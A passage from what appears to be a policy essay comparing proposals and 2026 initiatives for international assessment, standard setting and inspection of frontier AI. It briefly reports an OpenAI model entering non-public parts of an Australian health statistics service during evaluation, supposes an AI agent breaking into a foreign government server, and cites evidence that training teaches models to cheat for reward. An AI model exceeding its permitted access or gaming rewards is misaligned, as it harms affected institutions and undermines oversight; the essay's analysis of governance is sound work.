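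Most of these gains come from combining standard setting with inspection. Assessment benefits less because it relies mainly on published research, and confidentiality and bargaining would harm it more than the other functions. Separate bodies could also get some of the savings by sharing laboratories or exchanging anonymised results, but this is not easy to arrange, as ICAO found when it discussed a shared system for exchanging audit findings.

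### How many doublings fit into a cycle

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, meaning the time a skilled person would need for them. The UN panel cites a doubling every four to seven months. In September 2026, Britain's AI minister gave Parliament a newer figure for cybersecurity tasks. The country's AI Security Institute had found that the length of those tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

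We can use these figures to compare procedures:

doublings = length of the procedure in months ÷ months per doubling

| Procedure | Length | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long IPCC-style cycle | 7 years | 12 | 16.8 | 21 |
| ISO/IEC limit for reaching a final vote, without an extension | 3 years | 5.1 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Typical ICAO standard, from proposal to vote | 2 years | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
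| Annual report | 1 year | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3 |
| EU Code of Practice | About 9 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident | About 2 months | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The gaps are larger than they look because the growth compounds. Task length would grow between 3.3-fold and 8-fold over one year, and between 11-fold and 64-fold over two years.

Readers of an annual report may also rely on evidence more than a year old. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 covered evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, anyone reading the current one just before then will be using evidence about 14 months old, or 2 to 3.5 doublings behind.

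This is a strong argument against a seven-year assessment cycle for frontier AI, and against a standard that names particular tests and takes years to change. But the arithmetic does not show how dangerous the models will be. A model that can finish an eight-hour task is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can finish a four-hour task. The British estimate covers only cybersecurity, and models may be improving much more slowly at helping people with laboratory work.

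The seven-year figures also extrapolate much too far from the British trend, which rests on less than two years of results. If models began with one-hour tasks, 12 doublings would bring them to 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Twenty-one would bring them to 2.1 million hours, or about a thousand years of work for one person. Nobody has a test that long. We can conclude that a measurement from the start of a seven-year cycle would be useless for describing the models at its end, but we can't conclude what those models could do.

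Some findings and rules stay valid much longer than a measurement does. Evidence that training can teach models to cheat for reward still holds when models can complete tasks twice as long, and so does a duty to name the person responsible for a risk. Faster publication also would not create more evidence. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory was published about six months after its last experiment, so a monthly report would usually have had nothing to add about it.

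### What researchers have proposed

Researchers were debating a central AI body well before national leaders took up the idea. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew lessons from older international regimes. They argued that a central body would have more political power and be more efficient, but that it might be slow and brittle and would struggle to attract members while making strict rules. They concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

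Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, opposes a global AI agency because AI raises very different problems in different fields, and wants the UN to update its existing institutions instead. That is a good objection to an agency that covers everything from hiring software to weapons, but it is much weaker against a body that deals only with frontier models, because the issues there are more coherent. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, warns, on the other side, that a patchwork of standards can create or worsen harm across borders. He suggests that a central coordinating mechanism could help, which would be a smaller step than a central regulator.

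*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known division of labour, among four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A third institution would give more countries access to AI, and a fourth would conduct safety research.

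Ho and colleagues therefore keep assessment separate but allow one body to both set standards and inspect. They want a clear buffer between the Commission's experts and policymakers, which fits the argument about bargaining. Their reasons for combining the other two functions are less convincing, because by their own account the two mostly serve different goals. Harmonising regulation requires standards but no monitoring of compliance, while managing geopolitical risks, such as states racing one another, requires monitoring but no shared safety standards. Only the goal of safe development and use might require both, and there Ho and colleagues mark monitoring as a "maybe".

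A government willing to adopt common testing standards could stay out of a combined organisation because membership might later bring inspectors. Ho and colleagues recognise that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder, and that states may worry about inspectors exposing their secrets to adversaries. One remedy is to let states join for standards first and accept inspection under a separate agreement, much as states can accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol on top of their basic safeguards.

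On speed, Ho and colleagues suggest that the organisation work with faster expert bodies, and that small groups of frontier or like-minded states deal with urgent risks first. They admit that these groups may find it harder to bring in other countries later. They also doubt that a Commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus, and think less formal expert panels might cope better with rapid change. Existing panels and reports are closer to this less formal model than to the IPCC.

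*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to reduce the access that inspectors need. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions rather than individual AI developers, checking whether each country regulates its developers properly. Other states would refuse AI products from uncertified jurisdictions and stop selling them important inputs such as chips.

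The proposal resembles ICAO's audits, with national regulators doing the close inspection. Foreign inspectors would not have to handle a company's model weights, which avoids the worst conflict over secrets. The international body would also need far fewer auditors than ICAO, and they could visit the few countries with frontier developers every year.

The difficulty is enforcing the penalties. Aviation safety findings have force because the United States and the EU can turn airlines away. In AI, the countries most likely to defy the organisation are also the main suppliers. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other governments would have to give up many of the best models and chips to punish the country, and they might not do so. The EU has some leverage, because its market is large enough to matter to American companies. The threat would work well against a small state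 that tried to attract developers with weak rules, which is useful, but the two leading AI powers could mostly ignore it. Certification would also reveal little about a project that the national regulator was helping to hide, and the proposal covers only civilian AI.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that even assessment is too much for one institution. An assessment needs many participants and a broad range of subjects to gain wide political support, but these slow it down. Peer-reviewed research is the most rigorous evidence, but companies hold the most current information. The paper therefore recommends two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments deeply involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report only on the risks of advanced AI, hosted permanently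 outside the UN's process.

Governments followed half of this advice. The annual report on advanced AI has continued, though still without a charter. But at the UN, governments created a panel of independent experts who report every year without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of UN process because it might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

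The first fear has not come true so far. Critics of the UN panel complain instead that its preliminary report gave too much space to catastrophic risk. The second is harder to judge. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by a very large majority, but no government has agreed to its findings. Scientists have now produced two fairly quick reports, but there is still no slower report that governments have endorsed. Given the IPCC's struggle over its timetable, that may not matter much for frontier AI. A slower, endorsed report could still be useful on subjects that change more slowly, such as which countries share in AI's benefits.

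The two reports also share a leader, Yoshua Bengio. This makes coordination easy, but it also makes agreement between the reports weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups. Pouget and colleagues favoured shared experts and staff, but warned that linking the two processes too closely could slow the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive.

The same caution applies to the proposals. Robert Trager led the certification paper and contributed to both the 2023 paper on four institutions and the 2024 paper on assessments. Matthijs Maas worked on the 2020 and 2024 papers and on the review that sorted proposals into seven models. Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the co-authors of the 2023 paper. When several papers recommend a body like ICAO, the agreement therefore comes partly from the same people, though this doesn't make the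 ideas wrong.

### The leaders' call for an institution

On 21 September 2026, government leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

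The leaders cautiously refer only to exploring an institution, not creating one. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only publishing methods that national agencies might use. The leaders left scientific assessment out of the institution's tasks, which makes sense because the UN already has its panel.

Convening states is closer to emergency response than to any of the three functions, but it depends on them. Somebody has to define the threshold, which is standard setting, and somebody has to establish that a model has crossed it. If that is left to developers, the institution will learn of a crossing when they choose to report it. To find out independently, the institution needs to inspect unreleased models.

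By the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, so the signatories were mostly asking for verification of companies in countries that had not signed.

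### The Security Council

Two days later, France chaired a meeting on frontier AI as president of the UN Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

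Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He took much the same position in 2025, when he told a UN meeting that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

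China took almost the opposite line on institutions. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called on countries to align their rules and technical standards. He also called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and criticised exclusive "small circles" of countries in technology, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). His support for common standards does not imply that China would accept inspections. Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China initiated and describes as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

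Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that countries will get the full benefits of AI only if it is regulated. Shang and Tan also report that France urged states to write common rules within the UN and establish a global governance mechanism. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any international dialogue to rest on consensus between governments.

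Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions, so an inspectorate that needed the Council's authority would have little chance of being approved at present. UN members could found an organisation by treaty without the Council, but its inspectors would have no right to enter a country that did not join.

The heads of two American AI companies wanted more international cooperation than their government did. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both wanted countries to share reports of AI incidents. Their support helps because inspectors need developers' cooperation, but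 a common standard may also suit large companies that can easily afford to meet it.

### The American and Chinese arrangement

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

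In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave it a more practical purpose: the US and China would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could be the start of a common standard between the two countries that matter most. The alert channel is not inspection, because each government decides what to report about its own companies.

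EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert. It describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This gap is serious because if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government server during a test, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

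Other countries would also learn nothing from this channel unless one of the two governments chose to tell them. An alert between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident in New York on the day of the Security Council meeting.

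When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent presented this as a major achievement of the trip. The agreement amounts to a very general rule, and Bessent described no means of checking it. An inspector would struggle to establish afterwards whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

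### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of them had also signed the September call, while Britain, France and Japan had not. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

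The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Government of the Netherlands published in 2026, is more detailed than the September call but creates no institution. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and build a public repository for tools and results. They expect the existing network of AI safety institutes to help make results comparable between countries.

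This would improve scientific assessment, because assessors could compare results that companies now publish in different forms or not at all. Secrecy and publication would still conflict. Somebody would have to decide which findings are sensitive, and the most worrying ones are the most likely to be judged so.

The signatories rely on national authorities and independent evaluators for inspection. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now picks its own evaluators could probably continue to. The commitment on shutdown is firmer. Developers must have mechanisms to stop their models, including during training and internal use, which covers unreleased models like the one that caused OpenAI's incident that summer. But the Government of the Netherlands' text does not provide for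 an international inspector to check that the mechanisms work.

| Initiative | Scientific assessment | Standard setting | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, 21 September | Nothing new | Yes, if UN members create the institution | Help with verification, in a form still undefined |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | Nothing new | Proposals only | Proposals only |
| US-China arrangement | A private exchange of views | Possibly, through shared testing methods | None; each side reports its own incidents |
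| Paris Declaration, 9 November | A public repository of test results | A common evaluation framework, without a new body | National oversight and outside evaluators |

Governments have thus gone furthest on standards, where they can cooperate without opening their companies' files to one another. The Paris signatories also committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems. They see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.
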